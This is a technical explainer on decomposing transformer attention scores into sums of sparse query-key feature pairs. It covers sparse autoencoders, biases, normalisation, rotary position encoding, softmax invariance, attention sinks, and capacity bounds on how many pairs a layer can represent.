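# Decomposing attention's query-key interaction into sparse pairs of features

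## How an attention score becomes a sum over feature pairs

Language models such as GPT and Claude are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and move information between the tokens through components called attention heads. For each pair of tokens, a head computes a number called the attention score, and the scores determine how much information the head moves from one token to the other. Query-key decomposition is a group of methods from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs. These methods explain the score by rewriting it as a sum of terms, each of which pairs one thing the model represents at the first token with one thing it represents at the second.

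In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give an example of why this decomposition would be useful. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", and it continued the text with "Sally". Their group's earlier tracing method held the model's attention fixed, so the trace showed only that the model said "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", not why it attended to that word rather than another.

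### Queries, keys and scores

A transformer keeps one vector for each token, called the token's residual stream. Each layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them. A layer contains a set of attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the heads in a layer work independently, each adding its output to the residual stream, so researchers can study one head at a time.

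To score a pair of tokens, a head multiplies the vector x of the receiving token by a weight matrix W_Q, which gives the query. It multiplies the vector y of a possible source token by a second matrix, W_K, which gives the key. Queries and keys are short vectors of the same length, the head dimension. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) gives the usual rule for that length: the width of the model divided by the number of heads per layer. The score is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head dimension:

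score(x, y) = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) / √d_head = xᵀ W_QK y

W_QK is the query-key matrix, the product W_Qᵀ W_K with the division included. The expression is bilinear, meaning it is linear in x and in y separately. Doubling x doubles the score, and if x is the sum of two vectors, the score is the sum of the scores those vectors would get separately. The same holds for y. The decomposition into feature pairs depends on this property. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) notes that the rank of the query-key matrix is at most the head dimension, which is far smaller than the width of the model. Most directions in a token vector therefore have no effect on a given head's scores.

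For each query token, softmax exponentiates the scores of all the key tokens and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives a set of weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. In GPT-style models, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The head then mixes information from the key tokens in proportion to their weights, using matrices that aren't used to compute the scores.

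### Features and dictionaries

A token vector in a small model is a list of several hundred numbers, and the individual numbers seldom mean anything. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the vector space that represent something, such as the token being a first name or the text being in French. Their working assumption is that a token vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's activation, which is its strength on that token. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out this assumption at length.

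There can be more features than dimensions. Only n directions in an n-dimensional space can be exactly at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. In the same work, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on five features, with only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were always present, the networks kept two and dropped three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition. Because the directions overlap, whatever reads one feature also picks up a little of the others. In an attention head, this interference means that a pair of features can contribute to the score just because their directions happen to overlap, even though matching them serves no purpose. Elhage and colleagues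 said it was very unclear how far results from such small networks carry over to real models.

A real model's feature directions are not known in advance. Researchers usually estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the model's internal vectors. The first half of the SAE takes a vector x and computes activations f = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The second half approximates x as a sum of learned directions weighted by those activations. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The learned directions are called the dictionary, and L0 is the average number of them active on a token. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu et al., 2024) uses SAEs that each have 24,576 features for vectors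 of 768 dimensions, or 32 features per dimension.

A dictionary entry may not correspond to anything the model uses, and the same doubt applies to any list of feature pairs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment on SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

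Like an SAE, a transcoder has an encoder and a decoder, but it takes the vector that enters some part of the model and reproduces the vector that comes out. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applies transcoders to MLPs, so that a researcher can follow how one feature feeds another through weights that stay the same from input to input. A transcoder can also map a token vector to a head's query or key. However, as Shi and colleagues point out, circuits traced through MLP transcoders treat attention patterns as constants, which is the gap in the Aunt Sally example.

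### Multiplying out the score

Write the query token's vector in terms of a dictionary, with activations fᵢ on directions uᵢ. Add a constant bias vector b, which many SAEs include in every reconstruction, and an error e for whatever the dictionary missed. Do the same for the key token:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ uᵢ + b + e

y = Σⱼ gⱼ vⱼ + b′ + e′

The two dictionaries may be one and the same. Now put both sums into xᵀ W_QK y and multiply out. Three parts on each side give nine products. One of them is a double sum over features, three contain a bias but no error, and the remaining five contain an error:

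score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (uᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + bias terms + error terms

He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the double sum on a transformer of 1.2 million parameters that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Ge and colleagues then took it to a language model. As algebra, the full expansion is exact for any dictionary, good or bad. A poor dictionary just moves score out of the double sum and into the error terms, where it explains nothing. (The biases, the model's normalisation of token vectors, word position and softmax all call for corrections before anyone interprets the pairs.)

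The bracketed quantity, uᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ, is the pair weight, the score the head adds when both features are active at strength one. A researcher can compute it from the model's weights and the dictionary without running the model on any text. The pair contribution is the pair weight multiplied by the two activations, fᵢ gⱼ, so it is specific to one pair of tokens in a text. Liu and Deng (2026) make the same distinction in the derivation in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, where the weights are potentials that become score only through the activations. A pair with a large weight can contribute nothing because its two features never occur in the same text. Pair weights also depend on how the directions are scaled. Doubling a direction's length and halving its activation doubles the pair weight but leaves every contribution unchanged. SAEs commonly fix the length of each direction at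 one, which makes the weights comparable.

For example, Ge and colleagues looked at a text in which the word "WebM" appears twice. One head attends from the second "Web" back to the first "M", which lets the model predict "M" again. The largest contributions to that head's score paired a "Web" feature on the query side with a feature on the key side for tokens that come right after "Web".

### An example with four pairs

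Suppose a query token has two active features, a at strength 2 and b at strength 1, and a key token has two others, c at strength 3 and d at strength 1. Leave out biases and errors. The head has a weight for each of the four possible pairs:

| Query feature | Key feature | Pair weight | Product of activations | Pair contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | 0.5 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 3.0 |
| a | d | −0.2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | −0.4 |
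| b | c | 0 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0 |
| b | d | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1.0 |

The score is 3.0 − 0.4 + 0 + 1.0 = 3.6. The only positive contributions come from a with c (3.0) and b with d (1.0). The pair b with d has the largest weight, but a with c contributes three times as much because its features are more active.

A second key token with only d active, again at strength 1, has a score of −0.4 + 1.0 = 0.6. If these are the only two keys, softmax gives the first a share of e^3.6 / (e^3.6 + e^0.6), about 95% of the attention. Both keys have d at the same strength, so the pairs with d add 0.6 to each score without affecting the attention pattern. The first key gets more attention entirely because of the pair of a with c.

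### Why two lists of features are not enough

Labeling the features in separate dictionaries for a head's queries and keys doesn't fully explain the head, because it leaves out how the features pair. A second head could have the same four features but different pair weights: 0.3 for a with d, 1 for b with c, and 0 for the other two. On the tokens above, this head also scores 3.6 and 0.6, so it has the same attention pattern as the first head. If we remove b from the query token, the first head scores 2.6 and −0.4 and still puts 95% of its attention on the first key. The second head scores 0.6 on both keys and splits its attention evenly. We couldn't have predicted this difference from the feature lists or the attention pattern on the original text.

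Real heads have this kind of structure too. Kamath and colleagues changed their prompt to mention Aunt Mary Sue and end with "Aunt Mary", which Haiku completes with "Sue". In the heads involved, a query feature for "Mary" interacts with a key feature for the token after "Mary". Separately, a query feature for names of aunts and uncles interacts with the corresponding key feature. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the aunt-and-uncle feature, are weak. The researchers call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification, since they saw several other interactions contributing to the same scores.

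The same pair can also push different heads in opposite directions. When Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow, a "yellow" query feature and a "banana" key feature raise the score in one set of heads and lower it in another. With "red" in place of "yellow", the signs reverse. The first set therefore attends when the colour fits the fruit, and the second when it does not. Besides inspecting the terms, Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads, which changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

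### GPT-2 small and the indirect object task

Many experiments on query-key pairs use GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by current standards, so analyzing it takes little compute. It has 12 layers of 12 heads each, token vectors of 768 dimensions and a head dimension of 64. Each query-key matrix therefore has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries but a rank of at most 64.

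The favourite test case in this model is indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave a higher probability to the indirect object than to the subject 99.3% of the time. They traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads.

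The name-mover heads perform the last step. The three main ones are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero). From the final token they attend to the earlier names, with an average weight of 0.59 on the indirect object, and they copy the name they attend to into the output. Their stronger attention to Mary than to John comes from the query side. Another group, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), writes information about the repeated name into the final token's residual stream, which lowers the name-movers' attention to both occurrences of "John". Wang and colleagues separated that information into the repeated name's position and its identity, and found that position had more than twice the effect on the output.

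A decomposition of a name-mover head should therefore find key features for names and query features that favour one name over the other. Franco (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, used the task to trace the signals between heads through the singular vectors of their matrices. However, testing explanations by deleting parts of the model can be misleading on this task. When Wang and colleagues disabled the three name-mover heads, other heads took over and the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%.

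Features can also distinguish cases that look the same at the level of heads. Ge and colleagues compared the sentence that opens with "Mary and John" with the one that opens with "John and Mary". The same heads produce the answer, "Mary", in both cases, but through different features. When "Mary" comes second, the name-movers attend to it through a key feature for things that follow the word "and". When "Mary" comes first, the model relies instead on a feature for the main person or object of the text. Ge and colleagues describe their account as non-rigorous, and it is based on a close reading of one pair of prompts.

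## Preparing the score: biases, normalisation, position and softmax

The formula xᵀ W_QK y describes a simplified head. Real models rescale token vectors before they enter a head. Many add constants to the queries and keys, and most newer ones also rotate queries and keys according to position. Part of the resulting score then has no effect on the softmax output. A researcher who skips these details can produce a ranking of feature pairs whose top entries have no effect on where the head attends.

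### Biases

In GPT-2, a query is W_Q x + b_Q and a key is W_K y + b_K, where the bias vectors b_Q and b_K are the same for every token. The dot product therefore has four terms instead of one. In their 2024 tracing work, Franco and Crovella put the four terms back into a single bilinear form. They append a 1 to each token vector and add a row and a column to the query-key matrix. The enlarged matrix has four blocks, all divided by √d_head as before:

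| | Multiplies y | Multiplies the appended 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies x | W_Qᵀ W_K | W_Qᵀ b_K |
| Multiplies the appended 1 | b_Qᵀ W_K | b_Qᵀ b_K |

In GPT-2 small the matrix grows from 768 × 768 to 769 × 769, but its rank is still at most 64.

A dictionary's own bias adds to these constants. If x = Σᵢ fᵢ uᵢ + b, the part of the query that doesn't depend on any feature is W_Q b + b_Q. The score then has the four groups of terms that Liu and Deng write out: feature pairs, query features with the key-side constant, the query-side constant with key features, and the two constants with each other. Bias terms can therefore appear even when the heads have no biases. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, dropped the query and key biases that Qwen2 had, according to its technical report (quoted in Türkoğlu, 2026, *The novelty exposed*).

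### Layer normalisation

Before each attention layer, GPT-2 subtracts the mean of a token vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. The subtraction and the multiplication by the weights are linear, so they can be folded into W_Q and W_K. The learned bias is multiplied by the original matrices and added to b_Q and b_K.

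The division is harder, because the standard deviation depends on the whole vector. The usual solution is to run the model on a text, record the standard deviation σ for each token and treat it as a fixed number. Franco and Crovella factor this scale into their contributions, and Kamath and colleagues likewise linearise the normalisation before they compute pairs. A pair contribution becomes

fᵢ gⱼ (uᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) / (σ_x σ_y)

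The contributions still add up to the score on that text, but they no longer predict exactly what would happen if a feature were absent. If removing one feature cut a token's σ from 10 to 8, every other contribution involving that token would rise by a quarter, and the calculation with a fixed σ leaves out this increase.

Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, avoid the extra factor by giving their dictionaries the normalised vectors as input. This moves the dependence on the raw token vector's length into the activations, so a feature gets weaker when something unrelated makes that vector longer.

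### What softmax cancels

Adding the same number c to every key's score leaves the attention pattern unchanged, because the factor e^c appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

e^(sⱼ + c) / Σₖ e^(sₖ + c) = e^(sⱼ) / Σₖ e^(sₖ)

The term (W_Q x) · b_K depends on the query token but not the key token, so it adds the same amount to every key's score and cancels in the softmax. The constant b_Q · b_K cancels too. The key bias therefore has no effect on the attention pattern in a model like GPT-2. We could set the right-hand column of the enlarged matrix to zero without changing any attention weight, although this would generally change the matrix's singular vectors.

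The term b_Q · (W_K y) differs from key to key, so it stays. It raises the score for certain key features by a fixed amount, whatever the query token contains. Kamath and colleagues found such terms in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the "Aunt Mary Sue" example, the query-side bias interacts with generic name features, which suggests that those heads generally tend to attend to names. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the query-side bias interacts with "correct answer" features on the key side. The heads involved always favour correct answers, which a list of feature pairs alone would miss, and they do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer.

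Three of the nine products in the full expansion contain the key-side constant, and these cancel in the softmax if the constant is the same for every key. A dictionary's bias is the same for every key if the dictionary describes normalised vectors. If the dictionary describes the raw residual stream, normalisation divides the bias by a different σ for each key, so the three products don't fully cancel.

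### Relative attention

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) argue in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* that a decomposition should explain those differences. They use relative attention, which Franco and Crovella (2025) introduced in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. Relative attention is the score on one key token minus the mean score on the other key tokens.

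If we add a third key, identical to the second, to the four-pair example from the previous section, the scores are 3.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Relative attention on the first key is 3.6 − 0.6 = 3.0, and softmax gives that key about 91% of the attention. Relative attention on each of the other two keys is 0.6 − (3.6 + 0.6)/2 = −1.5.

Relative attention is linear in the key vectors, so it splits into pairs as the score does. We only have to replace y with y minus the mean of the other keys' vectors. In the example, this removes the pairs with d and leaves 3.0, all from the pair of a with c.

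The poster for the 2025 work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, gives a second property: if a key gets more than an equal share of the attention, its relative attention is positive. This is because the key's exponentiated score is above the average exponentiated score, which is never smaller than the exponential of the average score. The key's score must therefore be above the average score.

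The reverse doesn't hold, as very low scores show. A fourth key with a score of −6 would get about 0.006% of the attention. If its score fell to −10, it would get about 0.0001%, and the first key would have 91% in both cases. A method designed to reproduce the scores accurately would still have to account for the four-point difference. Wynroe and Sharkey say that a lot of the variance in attention scores is useless in this way, so they train mainly on the attention pattern.

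Relative attention on the first key also rises from 5.2 to 6.5 as the fourth score falls from −6 to −10, while the first key's actual attention stays the same. With the fourth score at −10, the second key has a relative attention of 2.5 although it gets under 5% of the attention, far less than an equal share of 25%. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, concluded that this linear substitute had introduced spurious components into the earlier traces. They now calculate effects through softmax itself. This makes the problem nonlinear, so they solve it approximately by removing the highest-ranked terms one at a time until the attention weight drops below a threshold.

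### Rotary position encoding

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token vector at the start, so a dictionary can learn position like any other information. One commenter on Wynroe and Sharkey's post worried that the dictionaries would mix position with meaning, and proposed measuring the share of each feature's variation that position alone explains.

Most newer models instead use rotary position encoding (RoPE). It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. In the dot product, only the difference between the two rotations matters. Without biases, for a query at position m and a key at position n,

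score = (W_Q x)ᵀ R (W_K y) / √d_head

where R is the rotation for the distance n − m. The head now has a different query-key matrix for every distance, and the weight of a feature pair becomes a function of distance.

Rotation also stops the key bias from cancelling. Suppose a head has two-dimensional queries and keys and rotates them by 60 degrees per token, and that a query feature and the key bias both point along the first axis with length 1. Before the division by √d_head, their term is 1 at distance 0, 0.5 at distance 1, −0.5 at distance 2 and −1 at distance 3. Softmax doesn't remove this term because it differs between keys, so the head prefers certain distances when this query feature is active. The term with both biases becomes a preference for certain distances regardless of content. Pythia, a family of research models, has both rotation and biases, so a decomposition of its scores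 has to keep all four groups of terms.

Franco and Crovella (2025) handle rotation exactly by using a separate matrix for each distance between tokens. However, a text of 1,000 tokens can need 1,000 matrices per head, and a pair of features no longer has a single weight. Kamath and colleagues presented their method for attention without rotation and left positional effects for later work. This is simpler, but it can't explain every choice between keys. For example, they expect a head to prefer the most recent of several names with titles, but the features alone may not distinguish it.

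Franco, Rohr and colleagues keep one fixed matrix per head and move the bias and rotation into the token vectors. Their construction amounts to calculating the real query, rotation included, and then finding a token vector that would produce it through W_Q alone:

x′ = W_Q⁺ R_m (W_Q x + b_Q)

y′ = W_K⁺ R_n (W_K y + b_K)

score = x′ᵀ W_QK y′

R_m and R_n are the rotations for the two positions. W_Q⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_Q, which satisfies W_Q W_Q⁺ q = q for every query q. This requires W_Q to have full rank. W_Q should also be well conditioned, meaning that its largest singular value isn't too many times its smallest, because otherwise rounding errors grow. The ratio was below 1,000 for every query and key matrix checked in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Google's Gemma-2 2B. Franco's shorter account, *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View*, points out that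 the practical benefit is needing only one singular value decomposition per head for all positions.

The drawback is that a feature no longer has a fixed direction, since x′ depends on the token's position. For pairs of dictionary features, this mostly means more directions to keep track of, because each pair's contribution still depends only on the distance between the tokens. The problem is more serious for singular-vector pairs. Shifting both tokens by the same number of positions, with their contents unchanged, leaves the total score the same but can change how it is divided among the singular-vector pairs. In a two-dimensional head, a shift that rotates both query and key by 90 degrees can move the entire score from one singular-vector pair to the other.

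Some recent models apply rotation in only some of their layers. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses rotation in its local layers, where tokens attend only to nearby text, and no position encoding in its global layers. Each head in a global layer therefore has a single query-key matrix for every distance between tokens.

### Normalised queries and shared keys

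Many current models also normalise each query and key after computing it. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen 3 and OLMo 3 among them. Qwen3-8B normalises them before the rotation, according to *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026).

Without this step, a longer query multiplies all of a token's scores and generally sharpens its attention pattern, while a longer key multiplies one token's scores across all queries. To test whether models use the key lengths, Tao and colleagues shuffled them between texts in models with 190 million parameters. The prediction loss rose by 0.188 in a standard model and by 0.00012 in one with query-key normalisation, which had already removed nearly all the differences in length.

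Query-key normalisation adds two more divisions for a decomposition to treat as fixed, and the approximation can be rougher than for layer normalisation. Suppose a key has a component of 3 along one axis and 4 along another, and the query responds only to the first. The key's length is 5, so after normalisation to length one the useful component is 3/5 = 0.6. If we remove the other component, the useful one becomes 1.0 and the score rises by two thirds, even though the feature we removed had a pair contribution of zero. Dividing by key length also makes any key-side constant from the dictionary vary between keys, so its terms no longer cancel exactly in the softmax.

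Sharing keys between heads is easier to handle. Qwen3-8B has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 key heads, so each group of four query heads shares one W_K. Each query head still has its own query-key matrix, but the four matrices in a group use the same 128-dimensional projection of the key token, so a researcher needs to project the key features only once per group. The heads in a group can differ only in their queries, which determine how each head weights those 128 dimensions.

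### Default attention to the first token

Attention weights must sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to a head. In that case, heads typically put most of their attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues in a 15-billion-parameter model, where the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average across layers and 83% in one layer.

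Franco and Crovella (2024) excluded these cases, reasoning that a head normally attends to the first token when it should leave the current token's vector nearly unchanged. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to treating the sink as separate from content. It traces the sink to a circuit in two of the model's blocks, which arises from the structure of causal attention and needs no meaningful text. But *BOS Summary* (2026), which reviews several explanations, mentions recent work arguing that the sink carries global information that affects the output. If that is right, excluding the sink also discards some content.

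A decomposition can include the sink instead. The surviving query-bias term can produce it by raising the scores of tokens with the first token's features, and Wynroe and Sharkey also found a frequently active query feature that raises the first token's score. In a poster, Franco and Crovella attribute sinks to what they call control signals, which are on the key side in GPT-2 small and on the query side in Gemma-2 2B.

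Keeping the first token in the calculation also matters in practice, because it is often the main competitor for attention. Suppose a text has 20 tokens, with a score of 6 on a name, 5 on the first token and 0 on the rest. The name gets 71% of the attention. If the first token's score rises to 8, the name's share falls to 12%, but its relative attention falls only from 5.7 to 5.6, because the first token is just one of the 19 tokens in the mean. The name's score minus the first token's score falls from 1 to −2. For a head that attends to the first token by default, that difference is the better quantity to decompose.

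## How many pairs there are, and what has to be sparse

The example with four pairs could be read at a glance, but real dictionaries produce far more pairs. With a dictionary of 2,400 query features and another of 2,400 key features for one layer of GPT-2 small, each of the layer's 12 heads has 2,400 × 2,400 = 5.76 million pair weights, or 69.1 million for the layer. These dictionaries are small by current standards. With 16,384 features on each side, as in the Gemma-2 autoencoders that Liu and Deng analysed, a single head has 268 million pair weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) mentions that Anthropic already trains dictionaries with tens of millions of features. Ten million on each side would give 100 trillion pairs per head.

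Nobody can read a list like that. Decomposing a head into pairs is only useful if nearly all of the pairs can be ignored.

### Fewer free parameters than pairs

The query and key weights contain far fewer numbers than the table. In GPT-2 small, a head's W_Q and W_K have 64 × 768 entries each, or 98,304 together. Multiplying all queries by an invertible 64 × 64 matrix and undoing the change on the key side leaves every score the same, so 64² = 4,096 of these degrees of freedom are redundant. The remaining 94,208 match the general formula for a 768 × 768 matrix of rank 64, which is 64 × (1,536 − 64). Twelve heads therefore have about 1.13 million free parameters. Once the dictionaries are fixed, these parameters determine all 69.1 million pair weights in the table, about 61 for each parameter.

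The entries therefore can't vary independently. In one head's table, 64 suitably chosen rows and 64 suitably chosen columns determine the remaining 95% of the entries. Training can't change one pair's weight without changing many others.

Low rank does not imply that most pair weights are small. For example, a table in which every entry is 1 has rank one and no zeros.

### Four claims called "sparsity"

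Researchers use the word "sparse" for at least four different claims about attention:

- **Few active features:** only a few dictionary features are active on any token, so L0 is low.
- **Few pairs per score:** a few pair contributions make up most of the score for one query token and one key token.
- **Few pairs overall:** across all text, only a small part of the table affects the attention pattern.
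- **Few singular-vector pairs per score:** a query-key matrix is a sum of singular-vector pairs, each made of one left and one right singular vector and the singular value that links them. A GPT-2 head has at most 64, and only a few of them contribute much to a given score.

It is tempting to slide from one of these claims to another, but none of them implies the next.

Having few active features limits how many pairs contribute to each score, but the limit can still be too high to be useful. If 20 features are active on each token, 400 pairs contribute to the score, far fewer than 5.76 million. Yet each of those pairs could contribute 0.01, and explaining the resulting score of 4 would then require all 400.

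A dictionary could also assign exactly one feature to each token, as a clustering method would. Every score would then consist of a single pair, but the table could still have 5.76 million different weights, and a large enough collection of text would use all of them. More realistically, a head that attends to earlier copies of the current word needs one pair per score but as many pairs overall as there are words.

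Liu and Deng's results show how lists can grow across heads. They apply softmax to each row of a head's pair table, as if every feature were a competing key token at strength one. A feature is a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, ten key features receive more than 95% of this simulated attention. Few features meet this threshold in the average head, but many meet it in at least one. No real text sets all 16,384 features against one another, so the simulation is better evidence about the weights than about what the heads do on text.

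Suppose only one feature pair ever occurs, which makes the list of pairs as short as possible. Suppose also that the head's 64 singular values are all close to one, and that each feature has components of equal size along all 64 singular directions on its side. If the two features' components match in sign, each singular-vector pair contributes about 1/64 of the score.

In practice, scores often split into a few singular-vector pairs. Franco and colleagues studied heads in Pythia-160M that take part in the indirect object task, and typically needed only one to four pairs to reach the relative attention on a key token. This method can somewhat undercount the pairs that matter, because contributions can be negative. If the contributions are 4, 3, −2 and −2, the total is 3, and the first term alone reaches it even though the other three are not negligible.

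Low rank alone doesn't explain the sparsity, which disappeared when Franco and colleagues rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values. The largest contributions also often came from pairs with some of the smallest singular values. In a toy model where they controlled the features, scores split sparsely only when the tokens contained features that the head had learned to match.

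A head with low effective rank, meaning only a few large singular values, is a different case. *Attend at the Right Resolution* (2026) describes a method that speeds up attention by keeping only some singular-vector pairs, with the number varying by head. The discarded singular values bound the error in the scores. This works well if the same few pairs are enough for all scores. It could fail to explain the Pythia heads, because the discarded pairs might be the ones that produce a particular score.

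### Why a long list can't be exact

A head of dimension 64 can match at most 64 query features one to one with key features if every other combination must have a weight of exactly zero. With N such pairs, the head's pair table has N nonzero entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is N. The table is the product of the query dictionary, the query-key matrix and the key dictionary, and a product never has a higher rank than any of its factors. Since the query-key matrix has rank at most 64, N can be at most 64. A layer of 12 such heads can hold at most 768 pairs.

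This limit applies to disjoint pairs, which have no features in common. If each of 100 query features for different verbs matches each of 100 key features for different nouns with the same weight, the list has 10,000 pairs, but the matrix of weights has rank one and a head can represent it exactly. A single pair, "verb" with "noun", would be a better description, and the 10,000 entries mostly show that the dictionary is too fine-grained for this head.

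A list of thousands of mostly separate pairs can only approximate the table, and it does so poorly. If the target is 2,400 one-to-one pairs, even the best rank-64 table misses 97% of it, measured by squared error.

Softmax makes this much less of a problem. Suppose a head assigns each of the 2,400 matched pairs its own random direction in the 64-dimensional query-key space, scaled so that a match scores 12. Two random unit vectors in 64 dimensions typically have a dot product of about ±1/8, so mismatched pairs score around ±1.5 instead of zero. In a text of 1,000 tokens with one feature each, the matching token still gets about 98% of the attention. A list of the 2,400 matched pairs would therefore predict this head's attention patterns well, even though interference in nearly all 5.76 million table entries means it would get almost every individual score wrong.

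The calculation assumes that each token has only one of these features. With 20 active on each token, 400 pairs contribute, and their combined interference is typically around 30 in either direction, enough to hide a match that contributes 12. A sparse list can be approximately right only if few of a token's active features project strongly into the space that the head reads. Training can help by keeping most features out of a head's 64 dimensions and by separating features that often occur together.

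### How many relations a layer can hold

Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, studies the limits of this kind of approximation. The task, relational graph recognition, has m items, each with a fixed vector of d_model dimensions, and a directed graph whose m′ edges specify which items are related. Given any subset of the items, the attention layer must find which items in the subset each one has an edge to. Here, items correspond to features, and edges to the pairs of features that matter. The resource is the total key dimension D_K, the number of heads times the head dimension.

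Adler mostly analyses a simplified layer that reports an edge when the highest score across the heads exceeds a threshold. He also covers a version in which each head applies softmax and the layer adds up the resulting attention weights.

The lower bound comes from a counting argument. The query and key matrices of all the heads contain 2 × d_model × D_K numbers. If each number holds a fixed number of bits, the layer has a limited number of distinguishable settings, and every graph needs its own. The number of possible graphs is the number of ways to choose m′ edges out of m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Comparing the logarithms of the two counts gives

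D_K ≥ constant × (m′ / d_model) × log(m² / m′)

Adler also proves the bound for weights of unlimited precision, assuming that a fixed margin separates the scores of related and unrelated items and that the weights and vectors are limited in size.

Adler shows that a layer can come close to the bound by constructing one. In the simplest case, each item has its own dimension and an edge to one target. Each target gets a random signature, a string of d_k entries that are either +1 or −1. This signature is both the target's key and the query of the item that points to it. A correct pair agrees in every entry and scores d_k. Two different signatures agree in about half of their entries, so they typically score around √d_k or −√d_k. With 64 entries, a match scores 64 and a mismatch typically scores around 8 or −8. For a threshold of d_k/2 to separate all the correct pairs from all the wrong ones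 with high probability, the signature length only has to grow in proportion to log m.

When there are more items than dimensions, the items' vectors overlap and a head can't identify an item cleanly. In Adler's construction, it compares the item's vector with the vectors of all the items in its charge. The right one gives a strong response, and the others leak in weakly, each bringing a little of the wrong signature with it. For a head that serves B targets, the main noise term is roughly

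noise ≈ (B / d_model) × √(d_k log m)

while the signal is about d_k. Halving the number of targets per head halves the noise. A single head that serves all m targets needs a width proportional to (m / d_model)² log m. If m / d_model heads share the targets, each needs a width proportional only to log m, so the total is proportional to (m / d_model) log m. For 2,400 items in 768 dimensions, dividing the work saves a factor of about three.

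The saving depends on the maximum or the softmax, which keeps heads without a match from obscuring the head that has one. If the layer added the raw scores, its heads would be equivalent to one wide head. Adler notes that the figure for a single head applies only to this type of construction, so a better single-head design may exist.

He then trained layers on graphs with one edge per item, mainly with 64 to 512 items in 16 to 64 dimensions. The smallest total key dimension that solved the task was about 1.19 × (m log m) / d_model. Excluding three settings with very short vectors, the factor was 0.97 instead of 1.19. In a more realistic test, he trained a full transformer block on a retrieval task with 6,144 token vectors from GPT-2. With a total key dimension of 512, blocks with several heads came close to perfect accuracy, while blocks with one head either failed completely or got stuck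 at around 81%.

We can use the formula for a rough check on real feature lists. The masking method in the next section keeps 25,000 to 51,000 pairs in a layer of GPT-2 small. With m = 2,400, d_model = 768, a constant of one and logarithms to base 2, the bound is 255 dimensions for 25,000 pairs and 453 for 51,000. The layer has 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, or 768 in total. So tens of thousands of pairs could fit approximately, although at most 768 disjoint pairs could fit exactly. The bound reaches 768 dimensions at about 100,000 pairs, which is under 2% of the 5.76 million possible pairs.

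These figures are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Using natural logarithms would reduce the estimates to 177 and 314, and the theory doesn't determine the constant. The bound provides enough room for any graph with m′ edges, but a list with many shared features, like the verbs and nouns above, needs much less. The masked list also counts a pair once for each head that uses it, while a graph would count that edge only once.

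Other differences make the real problem harder. Heads need graded weights, whereas the edges in Adler's graphs are either present or absent, and real tokens contain many features at once. His construction for softmax also needs an extra factor of log m, about 11 here, so even the shorter list would need far more than 768 dimensions. He leaves open whether this factor is necessary for softmax.

### Weights that exist only through overlap

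Softmax can make interference harmless, but the sizeable weights that cause it remain in the pair table. Olah and colleagues call these interference weights in an informal note that they ask readers to treat as preliminary.

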